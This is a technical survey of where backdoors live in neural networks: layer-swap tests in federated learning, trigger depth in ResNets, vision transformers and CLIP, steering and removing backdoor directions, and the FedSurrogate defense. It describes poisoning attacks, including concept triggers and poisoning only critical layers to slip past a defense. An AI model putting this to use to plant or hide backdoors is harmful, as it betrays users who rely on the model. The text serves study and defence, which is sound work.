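Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, introduced a test that swaps layers in both directions:

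1. Train a network on clean data, then train a copy of it further on poisoned data. The original is the clean network and the copy is the trojaned one.
2. Replace one layer of the trojaned network with the clean version and measure the ASR. Put the trojaned layer back and repeat with the next.
3. Rank the layers by how far the ASR fell.
4. Copy trojaned layers into the clean network in that order, adding one at a time, until the ASR has returned.

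The fall for layer $\ell$ is

$$\Delta_\ell = \mathrm{ASR}(\text{trojaned}) - \mathrm{ASR}(\text{trojaned with clean layer } \ell)$$

If $S$ is the set of layers copied so far, step 4 stops when

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\text{clean with trojaned layers } S) \ge \tau \cdot \mathrm{ASR}(\text{trojaned})$$

Zhuang and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95 and call the layers in the final set backdoor-critical. (Jebreel and colleagues' "critical layer", where clean and triggered images differ most, is a different thing.)

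In this invented example, a five-layer network gives the following results when clean layers replace its own:

| Clean layer inserted | ASR (%) | Fall in ASR (points) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | – | 92 |
| 1 | 97 | 1 | 92 |
| 2 | 95 | 3 | 91 |
| 3 | 58 | 40 | 74 |
| 4 | 90 | 8 | 91 |
| 5 | 12 | 86 | 91 |

The ranking is 5, 3, 4, 2, 1, and the target is 0.95 × 98 = 93.1%. Suppose the clean network's ASR is 35% with trojaned layer 5, 88% with layers 5 and 3, and 95% with layers 5, 3 and 4. The backdoor-critical set is then layers 3, 4 and 5. With $\tau$ at 0.8, the target would be 78.4% and the set would contain only layers 3 and 5, so the numbers of critical layers found in studies with different thresholds aren't comparable.

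The layer 3 results show why the test needs swaps in both directions. Inserting the clean layer 3 into the trojaned network also lowered clean accuracy by 18 points, so general damage might explain the fall in attack success rate (ASR). But copying the trojaned layer 3 into the clean network raised the ASR from 35% to 88%, which damage is unlikely to do, provided that clean accuracy does not also fall sharply.

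The procedure never tries layers 4 and 5 without layer 3, so the set it returns may not be the smallest that works. Ranking layers individually can also be a poor guide to the effect of changing several together. *No Free Swap* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model. A quick estimate ranked the very early layers as least important, but removing two layers based on that ranking raised perplexity by 422%, where higher perplexity means the model predicts text less well.

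### Backdoor-critical layers

Zhuang and colleagues first ran the test on a small convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of grayscale pictures of clothing. The attack depended only on the weights of the first fully connected layer. Replacing them with clean weights stopped the attack. Copying them alone into the clean network enabled it, while copying everything else did not.

The result is very clear, but that layer also has about 98% of the network's weights, going by the sizes that Zhuang and colleagues list. Poisoned training therefore had much more room to store a backdoor there than anywhere else.

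They then tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, counting each array of weights or biases as a separate layer. With fixed patterns as triggers, about 9% of the layers were critical. The critical layers differed between the square, apple and watermark triggers, but always included the weights of the final linear layer. With triggers produced by a generative network, 17 layers (41%) were critical. With an Instagram filter as the trigger, only three convolutional layers (7%) were critical, and the final linear layer was not.

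These comparisons don't isolate the trigger's effect, because the attacks also differ in how they train the network. Training alone can change the number of critical layers. At a learning rate of 0.01, it rose from 7 to 10 as poisoned training increased from 20 to 50 epochs (passes through the data), while at a rate of 0.1 it stayed at 4 or 5. Different initial weights mostly gave the same set of critical layers, as did moving the trigger around the image in the Fashion-MNIST network.

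In the image networks, deeper layers were more likely to be critical. The language models were less consistent. In BERT and DistilBERT, which classified the sentiment of sentences, the critical layers included attention weights near the output and linear layers in various blocks, but not the final linear layer. In an LSTM, an older kind of language model, only the encoder layer was critical. That name usually refers to the first layer, which turns words into vectors. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the set of critical layers depends heavily on the case.

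A control experiment restricted the backdoor to the same number of randomly chosen noncritical layers during federated training. In VGG-19, another convolutional network, the average ASR was 3%, compared with 84% for the critical layers. In ResNet-18, it was 46%, compared with 90%. Noncritical layers can therefore carry a good part of a backdoor in some networks.

Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*, applied layer substitution to the same three image architectures, with $\tau$ at 0.8. They report that the critical layers stay mostly the same throughout federated training, but they inferred this indirectly, from a backdoor that worked about as well when they updated the set of critical layers less often. Zhuang and colleagues also found similar sets from round to round, but using the first round's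 set throughout gave an ASR of only 37.9%. The set may change more over a whole training run than between neighboring rounds.

### What a swap measures

A swap shows where training stored weights that the backdoor needs. The network may detect the trigger somewhere else.

Suppose the trigger is a white square, and the clean network's second layer already has a filter that responds to white squares because they help it recognize windows. Poisoned training can leave this filter unchanged and alter only the final layer, so that a strong response counts toward "airplane". Swapping in the clean network's final layer then stops the attack, but swapping in its layer 2 has no effect because both networks have the same filter. The final layer is therefore the only backdoor-critical one, even though the trigger is decodable at layer 2.

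The TrojanNN attack retrains only the later layers, so swapping the earlier layers with those of the original clean network can't lower the attack success rate, even though the earlier layers detect the patch.

Something similar may have happened in the Fashion-MNIST network. The study's standard trigger was a 5 by 5 pixel square, and each neuron in the second convolutional layer depends on a region of the image that is exactly the same size. The convolutional layers could therefore have detected the whole square using filters from clean training, and the fully connected layer would only have had to learn to link it to the target class.

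The choice of donor also affects which layers look important. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) ran an earlier version of the test on ordinary networks by resetting one layer at a time to its random weights from before training. VGG networks on CIFAR-10 were sensitive to resets of the early layers but not the late ones, roughly the opposite of the pattern for backdoors. The two results are compatible because clean early layers supply most of the features a trojaned network needs, whereas random ones supply no useful features. Using a trained clean network as the donor therefore makes early layers look less important to the backdoor.

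Whether the final linear layer is critical may indicate how the backdoor works. If it is, the clean final layer can't map the trojaned network's features to the attacker's label, so training must have changed how that layer maps features to labels. For the Instagram filter, the backdoor still worked with the clean final layer. The convolutional layers had probably learned to give filtered images features that the clean final layer would also classify as the target class.

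### Large changes and necessary ones

The most direct way to find where training changed a network is to subtract the old weights from the new ones. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) does this for fine-tuned language models and translates each layer's difference into tokens. Its best translation method revealed every backdoor in the paper's tests.

But a layer can change a lot during training without being necessary. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each layer of a small network had moved, and the distance didn't predict which layers the network could do without. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) found abnormal values in the final layer, in the weights or biases for the target class. In a ResNet-18 with a Blended trigger, the target class had the largest bias. Zhuang and colleagues, who used other triggers, never found a bias to be critical. An unusual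 bias may therefore help detect a backdoor that doesn't depend on it.

Research on factual knowledge shows a similar gap between the layers where a network processes a fact and the layers where changing weights is effective. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. It used activation patching to measure how much each layer contributed to recalling a fact, then edited that layer's MLP weights to make the model give a false answer. The correlation between a layer's contribution and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The study did not involve backdoors, but its result is a reason to test the effects of weight changes directly instead of inferring them from activations.

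### When a swapped layer doesn't fit

Each layer learns to process the outputs of the layers before it. A clean layer inserted into a trojaned network may therefore disrupt the attack just because the surrounding layers were trained with a different layer, and a trojaned layer may fail in a clean network for the same reason. Foroughi and colleagues report that inserting trojaned layers into a clean network often lowers both clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR).

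*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) kept the early layers of a trained network fixed and retrained the later ones from scratch on the same task and data. Accuracy dropped when the split between fixed and retrained layers fell in the middle of the network, especially after layer 4 or 5. The paper attributes this to "fragile co-adapted features" in neighboring layers, which retraining the later layers alone could not recover.

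The mismatch should be smaller when both networks come from the same parent, as they do in Zhuang and colleagues' procedure. *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) combined layers from two models fine-tuned from the same base, one on mathematics and the other on a new language. Adding averaged layers as a buffer between the layers from each model did not help significantly, probably because short fine-tuning had hardly changed the models' internal representations.

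Swapping several layers at once is riskier than swapping one. In *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) averaged the weights of two trained ResNet-18s, which moves the weights only halfway to a swap. Averaging any single layer did little harm, but averaging a group of middle layers did a lot. They removed batch normalization, which rescales activations using stored averages, because it is known to complicate combining networks. In a swap, those stored averages would describe the donor network's activations, so a study should report whether it moved them along with the weights.

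A useful control is to train a second copy of the clean network for just as long on more clean data and swap its layers too, because some layers are sensitive even without a backdoor. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) fine-tuned networks on medical images and then reset one layer at a time to its original weights. In convolutional networks, the final classification layers were among the most sensitive to this change. A trojaned ResNet-18 may behave differently because it keeps its original classes, but the result is a reason not to attribute all of its final layer's importance to the backdoor.

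In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues got around the mismatch by retraining the layer they replaced. They gave 10% of the training images wrong labels, which the networks had to memorize. Returning single layers to their weights from earlier in training disrupted predictions on memorized and clean images at mostly the same layers, so this test couldn't separate memorization from ordinary classification. They then reset one layer completely, froze the others and retrained the reset layer on correctly labeled images only. For most layers, the network went back to giving nearly all the mislabeled images their wrong labels. The retrained layer had not seen those images since its reset, so the other layers must have held the necessary information.

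The same test would work for a backdoor. If the ASR returns after a layer is retrained on clean data alone, the backdoor doesn't depend on anything that poisoned training stored in that layer. If the ASR stays low, the result is inconclusive, because retraining may have found a different solution. In one layer of an MNIST network, accuracy on the mislabeled images rose above 70% during retraining but ended below 10%.

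### FedSurrogate

A server in federated learning usually can't run a swap test, because it knows neither the trigger nor which clients are malicious. Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, look for critical layers by comparing the directions of the clients' weight updates. If $\Delta_i^\ell$ is client $i$'s update to layer $\ell$ and there are $N$ clients, the layer's score is the average disagreement between pairs:

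$$d_\ell = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\cos(\Delta_i^\ell,\Delta_j^\ell)\right)$$

The server picks the five layers with the highest scores and groups the clients by their updates to those layers. It treats clients outside the largest group as suspects, then uses a fixed set of middle and late layers to clear clients it wrongly suspected and catch those it missed. For each remaining suspect, the server replaces only the five highest-scoring layers with those of the most similar trusted client. It keeps the rest of the update but gives it a weight of 0.3 in the average, compared with 1 for an ordinary client.

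The experiments used 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, with different mixes of classes in each client's data. These are averages over three attacks with small patch triggers:

| Dataset | Accuracy, no defense (%) | Accuracy, FedSurrogate (%) | ASR, no defense (%) | ASR, FedSurrogate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.16 | 99.10 | 99.69 | 0.09 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.05 | 88.78 | 97.10 | 0.16 |
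| CIFAR-10 | 90.05 | 87.65 | 81.91 | 1.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.75 | 66.68 | 76.62 | 0.24 |

On CIFAR-10, FedSurrogate wrongly flagged 5 to 9% of honest clients, depending on the attack. FLAME, the other defense that reliably stopped all three attacks, wrongly flagged about 32%. FedSurrogate depends on a clear honest majority. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 15% when 40% of the clients were malicious and 75% when 45% were.

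The scores may reflect more than the backdoor. With 16 honest clients and 4 malicious ones, 120 of the 190 pairs consist of two honest clients, so a layer can score highly because it differs between honest clients with different data. Abacha and colleagues don't list the layers their method chose, so those layers can't be compared directly with the results of layer substitution.

One of their tests suggests some overlap. When the malicious clients poisoned only the layers that substitution had marked critical, FedSurrogate still caught 95.5% of them on CIFAR-10 and kept the ASR at 1.08%. Those clients' updates looked normal in every other layer, so the layers FedSurrogate examined probably included some of the poisoned ones. The low ASR is weaker evidence that the five replaced layers were the right ones, because the server also cut the weight of each suspicious update by 70%. Replacing five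 other layers at the same weight would have separated the two effects, but Abacha and colleagues don't report that comparison.

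## At what depth image networks recognize patches and image-wide patterns

Poisoned training can store a backdoor in one layer while a different layer detects the trigger, so swapping layers can't show whether networks recognize small patches in earlier layers than image-wide patterns. The case for expecting patches to be recognized earlier is strongest in convolutional networks, because their architecture limits how much of the image each layer can use.

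### How much of the image each layer can use

Many of the studies of convolutional networks use ResNet-18. Its usual version for CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixel images has 17 convolutions, each with a 3 by 3 window, followed by one fully connected layer. The 16 convolutions after the first form four stages of four. The second, third and fourth stages each begin with a convolution that computes an output at only every second position, which halves the width and height of the feature map.

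Let $r_k$ be the width of the receptive field after convolution $k$, and let $j_k$ be the distance between neighboring positions in its output, measured in pixels of the original image. A 3 by 3 window reaches one position further on each side, so

$$r_k = r_{k-1} + 2j_{k-1}$$

Both quantities start at 1, and $j$ doubles at the beginning of the second, third and fourth stages. The receptive field then grows as follows:

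| Convolution | Place in the network | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First convolution | 3 |
| 5 | End of stage 1 | 11 |
| 9 | End of stage 2 | 25 |
| 10 | Start of stage 3 | 29 |
| 11 | Second convolution of stage 3 | 37 |
| 13 | End of stage 3 | 53 |
| 17 | End of stage 4 | 109 |

A 2 by 2 pixel square, like the BadNets trigger that Jebreel and colleagues used, fits inside the window of the first convolution, at a relative depth of 0.06. No neuron can respond to an entire blended cartoon before the eleventh convolution, at a relative depth of 0.61. In that layer, only one of the 64 positions in the feature map has a receptive field that covers the whole image. All 64 do from the fifteenth convolution on.

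These are lower limits. They give the first layer that could detect a complete trigger, and a trained network may do so later.

### Large patterns, small clues

The argument also assumes that a network has to see a whole pattern to detect it. Reduced color depth is a counterexample. BppAttack leaves 32 of the 256 brightness levels, so an ordinary brightness value falls on a surviving level about one time in eight. A 3 by 3 window over three color channels contains 27 values. If they were independent, the chance that all of them would fall on surviving levels without the trigger would be

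$$\left(\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^{27} \approx 4\times 10^{-25}$$

Neighboring pixels are far from independent, and a plain black area passes the test with or without the trigger, but a window with some texture contains plenty of evidence. That evidence is hard for a filter to use because a filter computes a single weighted sum, which can't check whether each value is on a list. The first layer may therefore pick up only cruder signs, such as the speckle left by dithering.

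Weak signs of a trigger can add up over a large area. Suppose triggered and clean images differ by 0.2 standard deviations at each position. A single position barely distinguishes them, but averaging 64 independent positions raises the separation to 1.6 standard deviations, and averaging 1,024 raises it to 6.4. ResNet-18 averages over the whole feature map only once, after the last convolution. It could therefore respond to traces of a trigger in its first layers without combining them all until the end, in which case different tests could disagree about whether the trigger's onset is early or late.

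The Hello Kitty cartoon leaves no such shared trace, so a network needs a separate detector for each position, even if it recognizes the cartoon by an ear or a whisker.

### Measurements in convolutional networks

The available measurements for convolutional networks tend to support the simple expectation. In ResNet-18, Hou and colleagues' t-SNE plots revealed a BadNets patch more readily than WaNet's warp, and Jebreel and colleagues' detector found input-aware triggers in earlier layers than it found the warp. But both methods can miss an early response, so neither result is a good test of where recognition begins.

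*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) compared more attacks by measuring the cosine similarity between the target class's features and the features of triggered images from other classes. For all tested attacks except the input-aware attack and BPP, the similarity was lower at layers 13 and 17 (in a ResNet-18, the last convolutions of the third and fourth stages) than at earlier layers.

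These two triggers may start pulling images toward the target class earlier in the network. But WaNet, which also changes the whole image, followed the usual pattern, so the results don't divide by whether a trigger is local or image-wide. Part of the usual decline must also come from ordinary differences between classes.

### Steering vision transformers

In a vision transformer, attention can combine information from the whole image in the first block, so receptive fields give no reason to expect image-wide triggers to be recognized in later blocks than patches. Karayalçin and colleagues made the most direct comparison of triggers in this architecture. They used trojaned ViT-B/16 networks, which have 12 blocks, from the public collection BackdoorBench. The attacks were BadNets, TrojanNN, Blended, WaNet, SSBA, BPP and the input-aware attack, though not every attack was available for every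 dataset. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and the poisoning rates were 1%, 5% and 10%.

For each network and layer $\ell$, they took $n$ clean images $x_i$ and averaged the difference between the activations of each triggered copy $T(x_i)$ and those of the original:

$$r^\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h_\ell(T(x_i)) - h_\ell(x_i)\right]$$

They computed this vector in two ways, from the [CLS] token alone and from all the tokens joined end to end. The second version keeps a separate difference for every tile.

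They then steered each network one layer at a time, adding $r^\ell$ to the activations of clean images or subtracting it from those of triggered images. Recovered accuracy is the share of triggered images that get their original labels back after the subtraction.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) uses nearly the same direction but divides it by its length. This makes directions easier to compare but discards the size of the trigger's effect at each layer, so anyone steering with the direction has to choose a strength. Karayalçin and colleagues kept the original length and did not tune it, so the push at each layer was about as large as the trigger's average effect there.

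They summarized each network by the layer where the two scores together rose most over the previous layer. For the 33 networks with an ASR of at least 90%, adding the all-token vector at that layer caused 93.7% of clean images to be classified as the target class, and subtracting it restored the correct label for 53.8% of triggered images. With the [CLS] vector, the figures were 67.6% and 21.3%.

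Recovery is probably harder with [CLS] because the other tokens still contain the trigger, and later blocks can copy it into [CLS] again. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the recovery they saw in later layers could also occur if subtracting the vector there simply stops the network from ever choosing the target class. Steering clean images of the target class would test this.

### Image-wide triggers can reach [CLS] first

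Steering [CLS] had almost no effect in the early layers. The attack success rate then rose steeply over two or three layers, at a depth that depended on the attack. WaNet, SSBA and BPP reached [CLS] in earlier layers than the static triggers did, contrary to the simple expectation.

For SSBA, the climb began at layer 6 on CIFAR-10 and at layer 5 on the other two datasets, a relative depth of 0.42 to 0.50. Recovered accuracy started to rise at layer 5 even on CIFAR-10. The curves had similar shapes at poisoning rates of 5% and 10% and differed only slightly at 1%, although attacks at that rate often failed. The other attacks were similarly consistent across datasets. The layer where the climb begins therefore seems to depend more on the trigger than on the images or the poisoning rate.

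Karayalçin and colleagues also fine-tuned two other transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S, on Tiny-ImageNet with BadNets and WaNet triggers. In DeiT-S, steering [CLS] worked only in the last few layers for the BadNets patch, but from around the middle of the network for the WaNet warp. The Swin-S results were similar, but Swin-S has no [CLS] token, so the researchers used the average over all tokens. Averaging dilutes a patch much more than a pattern that affects every token in the same way, which makes the DeiT-S result the better check. Even the DeiT-S comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the patch networks were fine-tuned for 5 epochs and the warp networks for 20.

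A more serious worry is that the networks in the main comparison differ in training method as well as trigger. At 5% poisoning on CIFAR-100, the WaNet and BPP networks had clean accuracies of 71.4% and 71.9%, compared with 81.5% to 83.1% for BadNets, Blended, SSBA and TrojanNN. Their training evidently differed in some way, which might also have changed the onset. SSBA is more convincing because its network nearly matched Blended's in clean accuracy (82.3% versus 82.5%) and ASR (98.0% versus 99.5%), yet its trigger reached [CLS] earlier.

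### Why the order might be reversed

According to Karayalçin and colleagues, the order arises because WaNet, SSBA and BPP leave traces in every token, whereas a static trigger requires detectors that depend on position.

The attention formula makes this more concrete. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write what one attention head adds to [CLS] as a weighted sum over tokens:

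$$\sum_{i=0}^{N}\alpha_i W z_i, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{N}\alpha_i = 1$$

Here $z_i$ is the vector of token $i$, $\alpha_i$ is the attention [CLS] gives to it, and $W$ is a fixed matrix. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over an image's 196 tiles and [CLS] itself. A trigger that adds the same vector $u$ to every tile then adds 196/197 of $Wu$, or 99.5%, to the head's output, while a patch that adds $u$ to only one tile adds 0.5%. For the patch to add as much, the head would have to give that tile nearly all its attention.

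A blended cartoon trigger falls in between. It changes every tile differently, so the changes may partly cancel when an attention head averages them. Earlier MLPs would first have to convert an ear in one tile and a whisker in another into a shared signal.

A head in the first block could still learn to attend strongly to a patch, so the architecture doesn't force a delay. The explanation also fits some triggers better than others. If a 32-pixel CIFAR image is enlarged to 224 pixels, the usual input size for ViT-B/16, each tile covers only about 2.3 by 2.3 original pixels. Reduced color depth might still be detectable in an area that small, but it is less obvious how a network could recognize a slight warp without comparing several tiles. Probing single image tokens for the trigger, block by block, would test the explanation directly.

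### Pasting the trigger back in

For static triggers, steering all tokens worked best in the earliest layers. This does not by itself show that those layers recognize the trigger, because steering at the very first layer is almost the same as pasting the trigger into the image.

A static trigger can be written as

$$T(x) = x + m(k-x)$$

where $k$ is the fixed pattern and $m$ is its opacity at each pixel. For a patch, $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. For Blended, $m$ equals the blending strength everywhere. If $\bar{x}$ is the average clean image, the average difference is $m(k-\bar{x})$, and adding it to a clean image gives

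$$x + m(k-\bar{x}) = T(x) + m(x-\bar{x})$$

Adding the average difference between triggered and clean images to a clean image produces the triggered image plus a remainder. With a blending strength of 0.2, the remainder is a fifth of the difference between the clean image and the average clean image, which slightly increases contrast. A vision transformer turns pixels into tokens with a linear map plus constants, so adding the average difference to the tokens has the same effect as adding it to the pixels. Any network with a working backdoor should therefore usually give the attacker's label, whichever layer recognizes the trigger.

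The same calculation explains why all-token steering did worse in early layers for WaNet. With a fixed warp, each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones, so the average difference between triggered and clean images is the warped average image minus the average image. An average of thousands of photographs is a smooth blur, and warping it hardly changes it. For BPP, the rounding errors mostly cancel when averaged. Adding either steering vector to the first layer's tokens therefore does almost nothing, so steering would fail there even if the network detected the trigger immediately afterward.

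All-token steering started to work for WaNet a few layers into DeiT-S and Swin-S. This success is more informative than the failure at earlier layers, because by that depth the network must have converted a change that varies from image to image into one that is similar across images.

Steering [CLS] has the opposite problem, because it is almost certain to succeed at the end of the network. The network computes its answer from the final [CLS] vector, so adding the trigger's average effect there should usually raise the target class's score. We can learn much about the trigger only from the layer where the ASR begins to rise.

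### Is it coverage that matters?

Blended covers the whole image, yet Karayalçin and colleagues group it with the patches because its pattern is static. A trigger's coverage and its dependence on the image are separate properties:

| | Same pattern in every image | Change depends on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Confined to one region | BadNets, TrojanNN | None clearly of this kind |
| Spread over the image | Blended | WaNet, SSBA, BPP |

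Blended and WaNet behave differently despite their similar coverage, so coverage alone doesn't determine when a trigger reaches [CLS]. The left and right columns differ more than the top and bottom rows, but because one cell is empty, the comparison can't fully separate the two properties. The input-aware attack belongs in the right column, though its generated patterns vary in extent.

The token-based explanation suggests a third property, whether one detector works at every position. A faint texture repeated identically in every tile would distinguish the theories. Because this texture is static, it should reach [CLS] late, like Blended, if the depth depends on whether the trigger varies with the image, and early, like SSBA, if it depends on a shared detector.

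### Evidence from adversarial examples and weights

Two further experiments by Karayalçin and colleagues bear on depth. In the first, they made adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to make a network mislabel them. They changed each color value by at most 8 on a scale of 255, then compared the resulting shift in [CLS] with the backdoor direction at each layer. These are average cosine similarities for images that ended up in the target class, in CIFAR-100 networks with 10% poisoning:

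| Layer | WaNet | BPP | BadNets | TrojanNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 11 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

For WaNet and BPP, the similarity jumped at layer 6. Images that ended up in other classes averaged only −0.13 and 0.23 at that layer, so the jump isn't a general effect of adversarial changes. The jump suggests that by layer 6 the [CLS] token contains a backdoor signal that small changes to the pixels can imitate. On CIFAR-10, the rise was smaller and more gradual.

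Changes this small can't draw a bright square, so they would probably fail to activate a patch detector in any layer. The low values for the patches therefore don't show that networks recognize patches later. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute the late rise for BadNets mostly to the fact that the images are classified as the target class. Some averages are also based on few images. Only 22 of 3,200 ended up in the target class for TrojanNN, compared with 1,327 for BPP.

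The second experiment used only the weights. The entries of $c_i^\top W$ measure how directly an attention block or MLP contributes to the score for class $i$, where $c_i$ is the final classifier's weights for that class and $W$ is that component's output matrix. For each class, Karayalçin and colleagues counted the entries above a threshold in the first few layers, and looked for a class with an unusually high count.

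The target class stood out clearly for WaNet and BPP, was often borderline for SSBA, and showed no clear sign for TrojanNN. Early layers in the WaNet and BPP networks therefore apparently produce features that the final layer already classifies as the target class, which is consistent with an early onset. However, the WaNet and BPP networks were also the two with unusually low clean accuracy, and SSBA, the better-matched comparison, gave a weaker signal.

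### Removing the direction from the weights

Steering changes one run of the network at a time. Karayalçin and colleagues also made a permanent change, removing the backdoor direction from the weights. If $\hat{r}$ is the direction with its length scaled to 1, the new weights are

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top W$$

This subtracts the part along $\hat{r}$ from every output of $W$. For example, if $\hat{r}$ were the first coordinate, an output of (3, 2) would become (0, 2). They made this change to the initial embedding and to the output weights of every attention block and MLP, so none of them could write along $\hat{r}$. The weights act on one token at a time, so $\hat{r}$ was presumably the [CLS] version.

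| Dataset | Networks | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6 | 0.3 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9 | 15.9 | 78.6 | 78.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8 | 99.0 | 1.3 | 70.7 | 70.4 |
| All | 33 | 97.7 | 6.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 |

The average is higher for CIFAR-100 because of Blended, the only attack the procedure did not remove. With 5% poisoning, Blended's ASR fell from 99.5% to 53.9%, while every other attack ended below 5%. Its trigger, a cartoon that looks different in every tile, might need more than one direction, but that can't fully explain the result, because the same procedure removed Blended on CIFAR-10.

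After removal, the 33 networks correctly labeled 64.7% of triggered images and 82.0% of clean ones. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of this gap to the trigger's distortion of the image. The BadNets results for CIFAR-100 with 5% poisoning are consistent with this explanation, since a small patch hides little of the image and accuracy was 80.7% with the patch and 81.8% without it.

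This is good evidence that most of these backdoors depend on a single direction, and that the direction has little other function. It is weaker evidence about depth, because the edit affects the whole network at once. Editing only the blocks from a given layer onward, and repeating this from different starting layers, would show how late a defender could intervene. The procedure requires the trigger, so Karayalçin and colleagues don't present it as a practical defense.

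### Attention heads and MLPs in CLIP

*A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, by splitting its representation of a triggered image into the contributions of each attention head and MLP. Patch attacks mainly affected attention heads, concentrated in the last layer, while image-wide perturbations mainly affected MLPs, spread over several late layers.

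On its face, this means that CLIP handles both kinds of trigger late, and image-wide ones slightly earlier. But the method itself favors late layers. Gandelsman and colleagues set out the decomposition for an ordinary CLIP. The residual stream is a running sum, so the final representation is a fixed linear map $P$ applied to the sum of everything that the blocks wrote to [CLS]:

$$M(I) = P\left[Z^0\right]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l} P\left[\mathrm{MSA}^l\right]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l} P\left[\mathrm{MLP}^l\right]_{\text{cls}}$$

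MSA stands for an attention block, and the first term is the initial [CLS] token. The formula omits some rescaling. Each term counts only a block's direct contribution to the output. If attention in layer 5 copies the trigger into [CLS] and an MLP in layer 20 converts it into the target class, the conversion counts toward layer 20. Layer 5's contribution includes only the part of its own output that remains at the end.

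In an ordinary CLIP, direct contributions come overwhelmingly from the late attention layers. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all but the last four attention layers with their averages, classification accuracy hardly changed. Almost any property of an image would therefore appear late by this measure, even one that the network detects in its first layer. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2025) argue in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* that direct effects fail to capture what CLIP's neurons do, and they instead trace each neuron's effect through the later attention heads to the output.

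The contrast between heads and MLPs is harder to dismiss. Averaging out the direct contributions of all the MLPs in an ordinary CLIP lowers accuracy by only 1 to 3 points, so there is no reason to expect the method to make MLPs stand out. Image-wide triggers still mainly affect the MLPs, which is probably a real difference between the two kinds of trigger. But the difference could be in how the network produces the output rather than in how it detects the trigger.

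He and colleagues also found that some heads in the last layer kept their ordinary roles, such as tracking color or location. Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *C² ATTACK*, saw something similar after fine-tuning a CLIP classifier on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets patch. They listed the five concepts most associated with each of four heads, for images with and without the trigger. The two lists shared no concepts for two of the heads and one concept for another, but all five for a head in the last layer. In a classifier trained on clean data, each of the four heads kept at least four of its five concepts.

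Hu and colleagues conclude that the backdoor mainly affects later layers. But all four attention heads they compare are in the last four layers of a 24-layer encoder (layers 20 to 23, numbered from 0), so the comparison can't show whether earlier layers changed less.

### When the trigger is a concept

Hu and colleagues propose an attack that leaves all images unaltered. The attacker chooses a concept, such as "engine", scores every training image for how strongly it shows that concept, and gives the target label to the highest-scoring images (1% of the training set in the main experiments). The trained network then gives that label to new images in which the concept is strong. The attack success rate was 100% for all ten concepts listed for CIFAR-10, and between 90.0% and 93.6% on Tiny-ImageNet.

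To find out how much of the encoder the attack needs, Hu and colleagues varied how many of its last layers they trained. The attack success rate approached 100% when they trained more than six layers and was lower with fewer. They suggest it was lower because a few layers may not have enough adjustable weights to hold the backdoor and still extract ordinary features, and because changing only the last layers may not alter the deep representations enough.

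The experiment measured where training could store the backdoor, so it does not establish that the network recognizes semantic triggers late. CLIP already represents many objects before any poisoning, so the frozen layers could have detected an engine while the trained layers only connected it to the label. Hu and colleagues also used both 12-layer and 24-layer encoders, and more than six layers is over half of the smaller encoder but may be little more than a quarter of the larger one.

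One of the three concepts in this test, "airplane", was also the target label. Most images that strongly show an airplane already belong to that class, so a high score for that concept would mean little. The other two concepts, "oven" and "engine", are better evidence. But the study didn't repeat the test with a patch, so it can't show whether a concept needs more trainable layers than a patch does.

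### The measurements side by side

Only rows with the same network and the same test are directly comparable. "Early" and "late" appear without an exact layer number where the source describes a curve but doesn't give the number.

| Trigger | Network | Test | Onset or affected layers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, TrojanNN, Blended | ViT-B/16, 12 blocks | Steering all tokens | Earliest layers, as expected from pasting the trigger in | Karayalçin and colleagues |
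| SSBA | ViT-B/16 | Steering [CLS] | Layer 5 or 6 | Karayalçin and colleagues |
| WaNet, BPP | ViT-B/16 | Steering [CLS] | Earlier than static triggers | Karayalçin and colleagues |
| WaNet, BPP | ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | Similarity to adversarial changes at [CLS] | Layer 6 | Karayalçin and colleagues |
| BadNets | DeiT-S | Steering [CLS] | Last few layers | Karayalçin and colleagues |
| WaNet | DeiT-S | Steering [CLS] | Around the middle | Karayalçin and colleagues |
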